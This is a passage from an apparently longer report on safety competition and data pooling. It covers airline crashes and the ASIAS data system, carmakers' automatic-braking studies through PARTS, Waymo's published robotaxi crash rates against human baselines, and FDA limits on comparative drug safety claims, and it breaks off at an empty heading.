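Passengers might punish an unsafe airline by avoiding it after a crash. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared US airlines' traffic after accidents with the traffic expected had there been no accident. It found little or no effect before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Savage summarizes the result slightly more strongly, as a loss of 10–15% of one month's demand. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, value the loss at about $40 million for an average-sized jet airline. The airline's stock-market value fell by an average of only $4.5 million, which Borenstein and Zimmerman concluded was quite small relative to the accident's total cost to society.

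Investors seem to care who was at fault. The magazine Regulation (1987) described a study in which airlines lost an average of 2.4% of their share value after crashes caused by pilot error and nothing after other crashes.

Passengers reacted more strongly in Taiwan. Savage reports that Wong and Yeh (2003) studied accidents there between 1981 and 1999 and found that the airline involved lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months on average. Other airlines' traffic temporarily fell by about 5%.

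A crash can help a rival airline, because some passengers switch to it, and also hurt it, because others stop flying. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, found evidence of both effects in the share prices of airlines that had not crashed. They measured how far each one's market overlapped with that of the airline in the crash. An airline with no overlap can't pick up switching passengers, so any fall in its share price reflects damage to flying in general. If airlines with more overlap do better, the difference is the gain from switching.

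According to *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, rivals' share prices fall after crashes that kill many people but rise after those that kill few. Airlines therefore share the strongest interest in preventing the worst accidents, since a small one may benefit an airline's competitors.

Two accidents in 2025 show how hard it is to isolate these effects. On 29 January, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In February, a Delta regional jet overturned on landing in Toronto. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Business Travel News that growth in Delta's bookings stalled almost immediately after the Washington collision, although the jet belonged to a competitor. Delta later cut its forecast of first-quarter revenue by $500 million. Travel Weekly's *With demand decreasing, U.S. airlines revise forecasts* reported that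 Bastian blamed about half of the cut on snowstorms, the Los Angeles wildfires and the collision together, and the rest on falling consumer confidence and government policy. American's accident probably did hurt Delta's bookings, but these figures are not enough to measure the effect.

On 12 June 2025 an Air India jet crashed after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. A week later the head of an Indian tour operators' association told Telangana Today that Air India's bookings were down about 20% and its fares down 8–15%. Yet the airline's market share for June rose from 26.5% to 27.1% (Sharma, *Not everything was gloomy for Indian airlines in June*, 2025). That figure includes the days before the crash, and the lower fares would have won back some nervous passengers. In July Air India lost 1% of market share, and domestic traffic at all Indian airlines was 2.94% lower than a year earlier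 (Outlook Business, *Domestic Air Traffic Declines 2.94% to 1.26 Cr in July*, 2025). The crash may have hurt the whole industry, but one month's decline could have other causes.

### Who pays the victims

The law makes airlines pay for most harm to passengers, whatever their safety record. The Montreal Convention of 1999 covers most international flights. If a passenger dies or suffers bodily injury in an accident on board, or while boarding or leaving, the airline must pay proven damages up to a threshold even if it did nothing wrong. Since the end of 2024 the threshold has been about $200,000 (151,880 special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account). The airline can avoid paying damages above that amount only by proving that its negligence did not contribute to the harm, or that someone else was solely to blame. The convention rules out punitive damages. National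 law generally governs domestic flights and injuries to people on the ground.

Under these rules, the damages an airline bears after a crash, *D* in Savage's model, are large in principle. But Borenstein and Zimmerman note that insurance covers most of an accident's direct costs. An insurer may raise the premium afterwards, and the airline cannot insure against losing customers. If the loss of customers is as small as they estimated, neither liability nor customers' reactions give an airline a strong financial reason to be much safer than the law requires.

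### One runway for everybody

Savage's model has a term for dangers that airlines share. The chance of an incident on route *j* with airline *k* is

α*j*(1 − S*k*)

where 1 − S*k* is the airline's own risk on an average route, and α*j* is how dangerous the route is compared with the average. Difficult terrain or a badly equipped airport raises α*j* for every airline that flies there. If α*j* is 3, two airlines with risks of one and two in ten million on an average route will have risks of three and six in ten million on this one. An airline can reduce its own part of the risk by training its pilots better, but α*j* is largely in the hands of airports and air traffic controllers, and any improvement in it helps all the airlines.

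A 2017 incident shows why airlines benefit from warning each other about hazards. A crew landed on a taxiway at an American airport with no control tower. The pilots reported their own mistake and said they had seen only taxiway lights. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) says that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The next crew to arrive could have made the same mistake, whichever airline it worked for.

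Airlines also depend on the same aircraft models. Boeing and Airbus build most large passenger jets, so a design fault can affect many competing carriers at once. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 Max in 2019 after two crashes, every airline that had the model lost the use of it. Aboulafia observed in Slate that neither Airbus nor the airlines without the 737 Max used Boeing's troubles to win customers. A briefing by the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), described other shared risks from armed conflict, including closed airspace, interference with satellite navigation and delays to aircraft parts.

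### How airlines pool their data

The safety data comes from two kinds of voluntary programme at each airline. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report mistakes and hazards, and the FAA generally doesn't punish them for inadvertent violations. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the airline downloads data recorded on ordinary flights and looks for values outside the normal range, such as an unusually steep bank angle.

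Many carriers were slow to adopt voluntary safety programs. FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) counted 62 of 94 US carriers with an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) and 33 with Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Carriers without them most often said they were too small or lacked the resources. Only one cited concerns about protecting data as a reason for not having an ASAP. For carriers with an ASAP, the most common benefit was safety information they could not otherwise have obtained, since pilots who expect a penalty are unlikely to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

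In 2007 the FAA launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to combine these records across airlines. Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the FAA, and gives MITRE's analysts access to records with identifying details removed. The analysts can combine them with radar tracks, weather and other data. *No Turning Back* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reported that a joint board of the FAA and the industry has to approve each analysis. By April 2011 the system could draw on 7.7 million flights and 83,000 employee reports.

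An ASIAS engineer told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2015 that members may use the data only for safety, and that their agreement forbids using it for commercial, competitive, punitive or litigation purposes. An airline can compare itself with the industry but can't look up a named rival. The FAA can't see which airline the data came from, and because it doesn't hold the data, nobody can get it from the agency through a freedom-of-information request. Officials said in 2015 that no member had left over misuse of data. By 2018 the members included 46 scheduled airlines, and the operators supplying data accounted for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

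The findings go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997. CAST develops remedies that airlines adopt voluntarily, although FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks. For example, analysts learned through ASIAS that the cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to take them less seriously. The analysts identified the causes, CAST drew up two measures in response, and pilots then reported fewer false alarms. A single airline might have noticed some of these alarms, but it had fewer flights to compare and could not have changed the arrangements that all airlines use.

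Airlines that contribute no safety information still get much of the benefit of pooling it. Non-members can attend Infoshare, a private meeting held twice a year where airlines tell one another about their safety problems, and CAST's remedies go to the whole industry. An airline loses little when a competitor uses its safety findings, which makes pooling them different from pooling profits. The airline would lose more if the competitor could use those findings in advertisements.

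The arrangement also helps keep passengers from learning how airlines differ in safety. Detailed flight data could reveal those differences long before crashes did, and publishing it would give Crandall the comparison he wanted. But airlines contribute the data on the condition that nobody uses it for such comparisons, and employees might report less if their reports made their airline look dangerous. The FAA could try to force airlines to hand over automatic recordings, but it would be much harder to force a pilot to describe a mistake that no instrument recorded.

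### How much safety pooling produced

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA. The agency credits CAST along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, but doesn't say how much each contributed. ASIAS began only in 2007, so it can explain almost none of the decline. CAST and the voluntary reporting programmes are more plausible causes because they were active for most or all of the period.

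Even CAST's share is hard to separate from the rest. The FAA required airliners to carry the ground-proximity alarms described above, which helped nearly eliminate a type of crash that CAST was also working to prevent. Flying had been getting safer for decades before CAST existed, and there was no similar group of American airlines outside the programme to compare with. The improvements to alarms and procedures are good evidence that pooling reduces particular hazards, but they do not show how much of the 83% is due to pooling.

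The January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport killed 67 people and ended a run of almost 16 years without a major crash of a US passenger airliner. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported in March 2025 that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other at the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The safety system depends on people acting on the data they collect, but the helicopter route stayed where it was until after the collision, even though these warning signs were on record. No airline could have removed the danger by being more careful than its competitors, because the FAA controls the airspace.

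### Whether silence lets standards slip

Voss feared that airlines would lose their safety margins if they stayed silent about safety. In his 2010 column he wrote that safety improvements were "publicly mandated, but privately discouraged". Regulators in many countries had to show that a new rule's benefits justified its cost, and crashes were so rare that few rules could be expected to prevent one soon. Airlines that exceeded the minimum were therefore exposed to cheaper competitors. He proposed that the industry jointly set higher standards, celebrate them in public and name the airlines that refused. IATA already required its members to pass a safety audit.

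Aboulafia also wanted common standards, but he thought an airline that exceeded them should do so quietly, without charging more or using this to attract customers. He argued that any hint that a rival is less safe undermines confidence in flying as a whole. But an airline that followed his advice would pay for the extra safety and earn nothing from it, which is what worried Voss.

If market pressure erodes safety, airlines short of money should have more accidents. Savage reviews several studies that test this. Nancy Rose examined 35 large scheduled US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and estimated that a drop in profit margin from the average to one standard deviation below it raised the accident rate by 7.5%. The relationship appeared among small and medium-sized carriers but not among the biggest. A later study of 30 US airlines from 1980 to 2002 found similar results. In Canada, however, smaller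 airlines with higher profit margins had more accidents, though those that spent more on maintenance had fewer.

This partly supports Voss on smaller carriers. At large airlines, regulation and the fear of a disaster may have been enough to protect standards. But large airlines have so few accidents that studies could easily miss a modest effect of money on safety.

### Where passengers can tell the difference

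Airlines' silence about safety matters less when passengers have another way to tell carriers apart. Barnett's figures put the risk of death at 1 in 14 million flights in the safest group of countries, about 1 in 2 million in newly rich and newly industrialised countries, and about 1 in 800,000 in the remaining developing countries. The risk in the last group is more than seventeen times that in the first. Fewer than ten accidents are enough to detect a gap that large, and groups of countries accumulate accidents much faster than a single airline does. Barnett found no significant differences between countries within each group.

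On a route between a rich and a poor country, passengers can use an airline's nationality as a rough guide to its risk, though they can't use it to compare airlines from the same country. Savage says safety is clearly a factor in competition on such routes, but he had no data on whether the riskier carriers have to charge less. His second example is routes where small regional jets compete with larger aircraft. Many passengers believe the smaller planes are less safe, and Savage takes no position on whether they are right.

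During the COVID-19 pandemic, airlines adopted some safety measures that passengers could see. Aboulafia warned in May 2020 that airlines would be tempted to compete on cleaning and on the space between passengers. Delta kept middle seats empty until spring 2021 and publicised the policy. Passengers could check whether the next seat was empty, which they can't do with the quality of an engine inspection.

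Passengers can also learn to avoid an airline with a notorious record, even if they can't rank the others. Taiwan's TransAsia Airways had fatal crashes in July 2014 and February 2015. The second happened while Suzuki, Phun and Yai (2018) were surveying the public about the first, so they could study how attitudes changed after repeated accidents at the same airline. TransAsia closed in 2016. Savage points out that nobody has worked out how many crashes it takes for an airline to become notorious, or whether other bad news can do as much damage.

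A crash can also hurt the reputation of airlines that merely look similar. After a ValuJet crash in 1996 killed everyone on board, people began to associate another discount carrier, Kiwi International, with ValuJet. Kiwi responded by advertising its "perfect safety record". That record meant little because Kiwi was small and had been flying for only four years. The FAA later shut it down for safety violations.

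## Automatic braking and robotaxis: pooled data and published crash rates

Carmakers advertise how well their cars protect people in a crash, but most also pool data on equipment meant to prevent crashes. They took the idea from airlines after a scandal over a part that many of them used.

### After Takata

Takata, a Japanese supplier, sold airbags to many carmakers. Some of the airbags could burst as they inflated and spray metal fragments at the driver. Because competing carmakers used them, car buyers could not be sure of avoiding them by switching brands. General Motors was also recalling cars with faulty ignition switches. Shepardson reports in *Auto Safety Agency Looks to Aviation Industry to Reduce Road Deaths* that regulators had imposed large fines and made some carmakers accept independent monitors.

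In January 2016, 18 carmakers and the government agreed on the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Proactive Safety Principles* (2016). The carmakers promised only to examine the airlines' voluntary, anonymous reporting system and consider whether something similar could work for cars. They went further on hacking. They already had a centre for exchanging information about threats, and they agreed to share countermeasures and bring in parts suppliers. They did not agree to stop advertising safety.

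On 22 April the U.S. Department of Transportation (2016) brought airline and car executives together to discuss what carmakers could learn from aviation, citing the airlines' improved safety record as a reason to copy their approach.

Carmakers resisted sharing data, according to Mark Millam, a vice-president of the Flight Safety Foundation who attended a NHTSA meeting of airline and car safety staff that year. In *Big Brother vs. Safety*, Millam (2016) blamed a lack of trust. He suggested that companies feared the regulator would use their data to punish them, a fear that airlines in some parts of the world still had. He was an outsider to the car industry and quoted nobody in it, but the fear would have been reasonable so soon after the fines.

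Carmakers also had less to gain than airlines from sharing reports of faults. The principles attributed 94% of crashes to drivers' choices and errors, and less than 1% to vehicle defects alone. Airlines employ the pilots and mechanics whose mistakes they want to learn about, whereas carmakers do not employ the people who drive their cars.

The carmakers found it easier to agree on equipment. In March 2016, 20 makers with more than 99% of the US market pledged to make automatic emergency braking standard on new cars by 2022. These systems detect an imminent collision and brake if the driver doesn't. Once every new car has automatic braking, no maker can win customers just by offering it, though one maker's version may still work better than another's.

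### What carmakers pool, and what they keep anonymous

In 2017 a group of carmakers began working with NHTSA and MITRE to adapt ASIAS, the airlines' data pool, for cars. A year later they formed the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). MITRE, which also runs ASIAS, runs the partnership and is the only party that handles every maker's data. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, members receive combined, anonymous results. A maker can compare its cars with the average but not with a named rival.

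NHTSA has one vote in the partnership, the same as each carmaker, and nothing goes ahead unless every member agrees. The regulator therefore can't turn PARTS into an investigation, but any carmaker can block a study that might embarrass it. Members may leave at any time, and the Department of Transportation pays the whole cost.

The data is less sensitive than the employee reports and flight recordings that airlines share. For the main PARTS studies, carmakers contributed lists of the equipment on each vehicle, and the crash records came from police reports. MITRE's analysts linked the two to see whether cars with automatic braking crashed less.

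The study PARTS released in January 2025 used data from nine carmakers and covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reported that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) followed in November and used the same vehicle data. Of the 7.7 million vehicles the analysts matched to crashes, 2.1 million were in the kinds of crash the equipment is meant to prevent.

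The main method in the November study, quasi-induced exposure, doesn't require knowing how far each car travelled. It uses crashes that the equipment cannot prevent as a stand-in for mileage. A car's own automatic braking does nothing to stop someone else from running into the back of it, for example, so the number of such crashes gives an idea of how much a group of cars is on the road. If *S* is the number of times the cars in a group hit the vehicle in front, and *C* the number of crashes that braking could not have prevented, the reduction is

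1 − (*S*₁/*C*₁) / (*S*₀/*C*₀)

where 1 stands for cars with automatic braking and 0 for cars without it. Suppose that for every 1,000 crashes of the unpreventable kind, cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 1,000 times and cars with it do so 510 times. The reduction is then 49%. PARTS also adjusted for differences in drivers, vehicles and road conditions.

The analysts estimated by this method that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by 49.1%, and those with moderate or worse injuries by 55.3%. A separate PARTS study that did use vehicles' mileage found a 50% reduction. The analysts knew whether a car was built with the system but not whether the driver had switched it off, so the figures may understate how well it works when it is on.

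Other equipment was much less effective. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists cut the relevant crashes by only 8.5%, and systems that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane had no significant effect. A carmaker that sells lane warnings would have little reason to publish that result about its own cars, but a pooled study doesn't single out any brand.

PARTS probably has enough data to rank its members. If one maker's braking prevented 50% of rear-end crashes and another's prevented 40%, the counting rule would require about 950 rear-end crashes between them to detect the difference. The real requirement is higher because the count of unpreventable crashes is also subject to chance, but it is probably a few thousand crashes in all, a tiny fraction of the 2.1 million crashes. Carmakers, unlike airlines, have enough crashes to rank one another, but they have chosen to keep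 the results anonymous.

Carmakers that pool data through PARTS still compete on driver-assistance equipment. In May 2026 NHTSA announced that the Tesla Model Y was the first car to pass its new tests of four driver-assistance features, including automatic braking for pedestrians, according to CollisionWeek's *Tesla Model Y First to Pass NHTSA’s New ADAS Pass/Fail Tests* (2026). Tesla can advertise that result, but not its results in PARTS, which are averaged with those of other carmakers.

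Tesla and Volkswagen recently joined PARTS, which had 11 carmakers in November 2025 and now lists 13, accounting for about 90% of new US car sales. Its research has moved on to how performance varies across drivers, roads and conditions, which PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examines.

These studies would probably not have caught the Takata defect. PARTS measures how well a type of equipment works on average and does not collect reports of failing parts. Regulators had cited airlines' search for faulty parts as a model, but the carmakers pooled data for a different purpose.

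### Waymo's crash rates

Robotaxis are cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes and promotes its crash rates. In June, Waymo (2026) announced on its blog that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles, or over 250 human lifetimes of driving, with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

Waymo's latest figures run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in five areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The rate of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle was also 82% lower. The rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone was 95% lower, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

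The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo also divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the airbag figures this way, and the reduction there is just as large.

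In *Rise of the machines*, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's record with a different method. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%.

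In both comparisons, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the human baselines can differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the streets where Waymo drives, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. They also left out Waymo's most minor incidents, which lowered its own rate from 0.67 to 0.31. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate by Waymo's method and 76% lower by theirs. For all reportable crashes in the city, with or without injuries, they found a reduction of only 35%.

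Robotaxis also have an advantage in injury statistics because they often travel empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

Another objection is that the average driver is a poor standard, a point Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes in its title. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating those rates doesn't make a robotaxi safe. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but their age explains little of the difference. In an insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

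Waymo says there are no public data on the crash rate of ride-hailing drivers. A passenger choosing between a ride-hailing driver and a robotaxi would want to know that rate.

### What other companies disclose

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other robotaxi companies publish little or no mileage. In 2018, Tesla began publishing miles between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance system. But a human supervises that system, so the figures measure the driver and the software together and are weak evidence of how safely a Tesla would drive with nobody at the wheel.

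Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. NHTSA's 2021 standing general order applies to makers and operators of automated vehicles and of cars with driver assistance that can steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. The current version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, introduced minimum levels of property damage for reporting. For cars with driver assistance, it also dropped the requirement to report crashes in which the car needed towing but nobody died or went to hospital, no airbag deployed and the car did not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that regulators needed more data on such systems.

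*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses crash reports alone to compare the mix of crash types with that of human drivers, and it covers every company that files them. But a company with a high share of crashes at intersections may just have few crashes of other kinds. Companies can also black out parts of their crash descriptions, and some have blacked out all of them.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, so that anyone could calculate comparable incident rates. Until then, each company can decide whether the public sees its rate. By the unravelling argument, passengers should suspect the worst of a company that doesn't publish its rate, but a small fleet may have driven too few miles for its rate to be reliable.

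### How many miles are enough

When Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, nobody could say whether it injured people less often than human drivers did. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculated how many miles automated cars would have to be driven to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

They started with a car that never fails. Let *F* be the human rate of deaths per mile, so that *R* = 1 − *F* is the chance of driving one mile without a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. To rule out with confidence *C* that the car is as dangerous as a human driver, *n* has to be large enough that such a car would get through it without a death no more than 1 − *C* of the time. This gives

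*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

At the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives 275 million miles for 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. If the cars were as deadly as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

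Injuries are common enough that comparing their rates takes far less driving. At the 2013 rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 4 million miles, which Waymo passed long ago. Its cars do crash, which raises the requirement, but its roughly 180 injury crashes and 80 airbag crashes are too far below the human figures for chance to explain the difference. Waymo has also driven far enough to compare serious injuries. With three such crashes, and Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, about 37 million miles would be enough.

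Waymo has not driven enough miles to pass the threshold for deaths. Its 271 million miles are just short of the 275 million required with no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. The answer also depends on the baseline. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in the cities where Waymo operated. At that rate, an average driver would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so one or two more or fewer could change the conclusion. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles, and it doesn't report deaths separately.

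Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has not refuted this, because most of its miles came from running a commercial service. Passengers and other road users were exposed to whatever risk there was before anyone could measure it well.

### Why Waymo advertises what carmakers pool

Waymo can measure its safety on its own because it operates its cars, knows how far they have driven, and has sensors that record each collision. A carmaker usually sells its cars and must learn about their crashes from someone else. Pooling data also gives smaller makers enough cases to study and saves each of them from negotiating with every state.

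Because incidents are frequent enough for ranking in both cases, the difference has more to do with what buyers can observe than with crash frequency. Passengers cannot judge a robotaxi's software by riding in it, but they can learn something about the exact service they are buying from a published rate. Car buyers can learn from the PARTS average that automatic braking is worth having, but that no longer helps much in choosing a car because nearly every new one has it. They need a comparison of particular models, which NHTSA's tests are beginning to provide.

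Carmakers also depend more on shared suppliers than Waymo does. Several may buy cameras, radar or braking parts from the same company, as they did airbags from Takata. Waymo develops its own driving system, so it can claim more of the credit for its record.

Liability differs as well. If a driver fails to stop and automatic braking does not prevent the crash, the driver's insurer usually pays. A robotaxi at fault has no driver to blame, so the obvious party to sue is the company that runs it. Waymo therefore has a strong reason to prevent crashes even if passengers ignore its statistics. Publishing those statistics adds little to its legal risk, since it already has to report the crashes to NHTSA.

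Waymo's published crash record also distinguishes it from other robotaxi companies, which gives it some protection if a rival causes a serious crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

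Yet Waymo compares itself with human drivers, not with other robotaxi companies. Airlines similarly say that flying is safer than driving, and nobody regards that as a breach of their understanding not to compete on safety. But Waymo competes with human drivers for the same trips, so its claim can win customers from them. Robotaxi companies do not yet compete with one another on published crash rates.

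They could do so fairly soon. Suppose a rival had twice Waymo's rate of injury crashes and a tenth of the two companies' combined mileage. By the counting rule, the difference would show once the rival had driven about 17 million driverless miles and Waymo about 150 million. Waymo has already driven more than that. The rival would also have to publish its mileage.

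## Prescription drugs: safety comparisons only with proof

A drug company can advertise its medicine as safer than a rival's only if it has evidence that will satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Waymo, by contrast, needed no one's permission to announce that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The FDA also decides whether a company may sell a medicine in the United States, and some proposals would give regulators the same power over AI models.

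### What counts as proof

Under FDA's *21 CFR Part 202*, an advertisement is misleading if it states or implies that a drug is safer than another "in some particular" without substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, and clinical experience must be adequately documented. The rule also applies when a company makes the comparison by quoting someone else's article.

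Carmakers can get comparative evidence from IIHS, which puts competing models through the same crash tests. Nobody routinely does this for drugs. To win approval, a company has to show that its drug works and that the benefits outweigh the risks, often by testing it against a placebo. Two approved drugs for the same illness may therefore never have been tested against each other.

On 28 April 2025 the FDA objected to a slide deck Mayne Pharma had prepared for talks to doctors about Nextstellis, a contraceptive pill. Nextstellis contains the estrogen estetrol, while many other pills contain ethinyl estradiol. The slides called estetrol a "low-impact" estrogen with minimal effect on the liver. The FDA said this implied that Nextstellis was safer than other pills containing estrogen, and that it knew of no data to support the suggestion.

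The slides cited two articles for one comparison of estetrol with ethinyl estradiol, but neither article had tested them against each other. Other slides marked differences in blood-clotting measures as statistically significant. The study they cited had not specified in advance how large a difference would matter to patients, so the FDA treated its figures as descriptive. The preceding slide warned doctors not to draw clinical conclusions from the results, but the agency said the warning did not correct the misleading impression.

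The FDA also objected that the slides played down known risks, including blood clots and liver disease, and left out important facts about migraine, high potassium and irregular bleeding. Estetrol may still be safer than other estrogens, because the FDA's complaint on that point was only that nobody had shown it. By 2 June the FDA considered that Mayne had addressed the violations. Capital Brief's *Mayne Pharma in trading pause amid FDA concerns* reported that the company's shares had fallen 12.2% after the letter, although Mayne said it did not consider the letter material to its share price. Mayne was awaiting a takeover at the time, so investors may have worried more about the deal than about the slides. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s ‘Incremental Step’ On Rx Ads* reported that the FDA also sent Sarfez a warning letter that year for claiming, without support, that its diuretic was superior to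 generic versions.

### What comparisons do to patients' judgement

An advertisement can change how safe a drug seems without comparing its safety with anything. O'Donoghue, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of comparative claims in prescription drug direct-to-consumer advertising on consumer perceptions*, tested this in two FDA-sponsored experiments. In the first, 1,934 people with osteoarthritis saw an advertisement for an invented drug. Some versions compared its effectiveness with that of a named or unnamed competitor, and others made no comparison. People who saw a print advertisement that named a competitor thought the drug was more effective and less risky than the other participants did. Video advertisements had no such effect.

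The second experiment had 5,317 participants with high cholesterol or a high body mass index. The advertisements compared what the drugs treated, how patients took them or how they worked. Naming a competitor again made the new drug seem more effective, this time in both print and video. But in print, the new drug also seemed riskier when the advertisement named the competitor than when it left the competitor unnamed.

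Gaffney (2014), in *Comparative Claims in Advertising Make Drugs Seem Safer, More Effective*, reported average risk scores of 3.98 for advertisements with a comparison and 4.90 for those without, on a scale where 7 was the most dangerous. He wrote that the effect held in both experiments, but the second experiment's print result contradicts this. Comparisons can evidently distort people's sense of risk, though not always in the advertiser's favour. The strongest argument for allowing such claims is that a true safety comparison would help patients choose, but neither experiment tested this.

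### Two million reports and no ranking

Airlines crash too rarely to be ranked by safety, but drugs have plenty of incidents, which the FDA publishes under the products' names. Its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) received more than two million reports a year from companies, health professionals and the public, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA starts publishing daily adverse event data*. Unlike airlines, drug manufacturers contribute to a common pool because the law requires them to report the cases they learn of.

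These reports can't simply go into the counting rule. For a given side effect, the number of reports *R* about a drug is

*R* = *N* × *r* × *q*

where *N* is the number of people taking it, *r* the share of them who suffer the event, and *q* the share of those cases that anyone reports. To compare drugs A and B, one needs the ratio of their event rates:

*r*A / *r*B = (*R*A / *R*B) ÷ [(*N*A / *N*B) × (*q*A / *q*B)]

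FAERS supplies only the first term on the right. Suppose it holds 300 reports of liver injury for A and 100 for B, and that A has five times as many users. A's true rate of liver injury is less than a third of B's if doctors report twice as large a share of A's cases, but 20% higher than B's if they report half as large a share. The 400 reports are consistent with both possibilities, and another 40,000 in the same proportions would not show which is correct.

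Even the number of users is uncertain. American pharmacies filled about 70 million prescriptions for the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib in 2017, according to Pink Sheet's *Celebrex PRECISION Trial* (2018). A prescription count doesn't show how long people took the pills, and it leaves out ibuprofen and naproxen bought without a prescription.

Even if all these numbers were known, the rates could mislead, because doctors give different drugs to different patients. The Arthritis Foundation's *FDA Advisory Panel Recommends Softening “Celebrex” Safety Labeling* notes that doctors often prescribe celecoxib to arthritis patients with a higher risk of stomach and bowel side effects. Those patients could have more bleeding than ibuprofen users even if celecoxib were gentler on the stomach.

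Analysts can search the reports without knowing *N*. They take the share of a drug's reports that mention an event and divide it by the share among all drugs. If liver injury makes up 4% of one drug's reports and 1% of the whole database, the ratio is 4 and the drug deserves a closer look. But a drug that causes few other complaints will have a high ratio for the one it does cause. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (2024) warns that comparing these ratios doesn't show which drug is riskier. *QT-related adverse events with ondansetron and olanzapine* (2026), which used FAERS to study two drugs that cancer doctors give for nausea, did not rank them for the same reasons.

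The antipsychotic sertindole shows how uneven reporting can distort safety comparisons. Regulators suspended it after sudden deaths and fatal heart rhythm disturbances appeared to be about ten times as common among its adverse-event reports as among those for similar drugs. Doctors had to monitor the hearts of patients on sertindole but not of patients on the other drugs, and a letter had warned them of the danger, so they were more likely to notice and report heart trouble with sertindole. Regulators lifted the suspension almost three years later.

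The FDA has since made the reports much easier to see. In August 2025 it began publishing FAERS data daily instead of quarterly, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *FDA Begins Real-Time Reporting of Adverse Event Data* (2025). In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace FAERS and its other databases, which together handled about six million reports a year on products from vaccines to animal food. Daily publication may help people spot a new hazard sooner, but it doesn't provide *N* or *q*.

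Before opening AEMS, users must accept a disclaimer, reproduced by the law firm Reed Smith, that the data alone cannot be used to establish event rates or "compare event rates between products". The FDA also cautions that the reports are unverified and include duplicates. Reed Smith, which writes from the side of companies defending lawsuits, welcomed the disclaimer as material for cross-examining plaintiffs' experts who rely on the reports.

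### What a fair comparison takes

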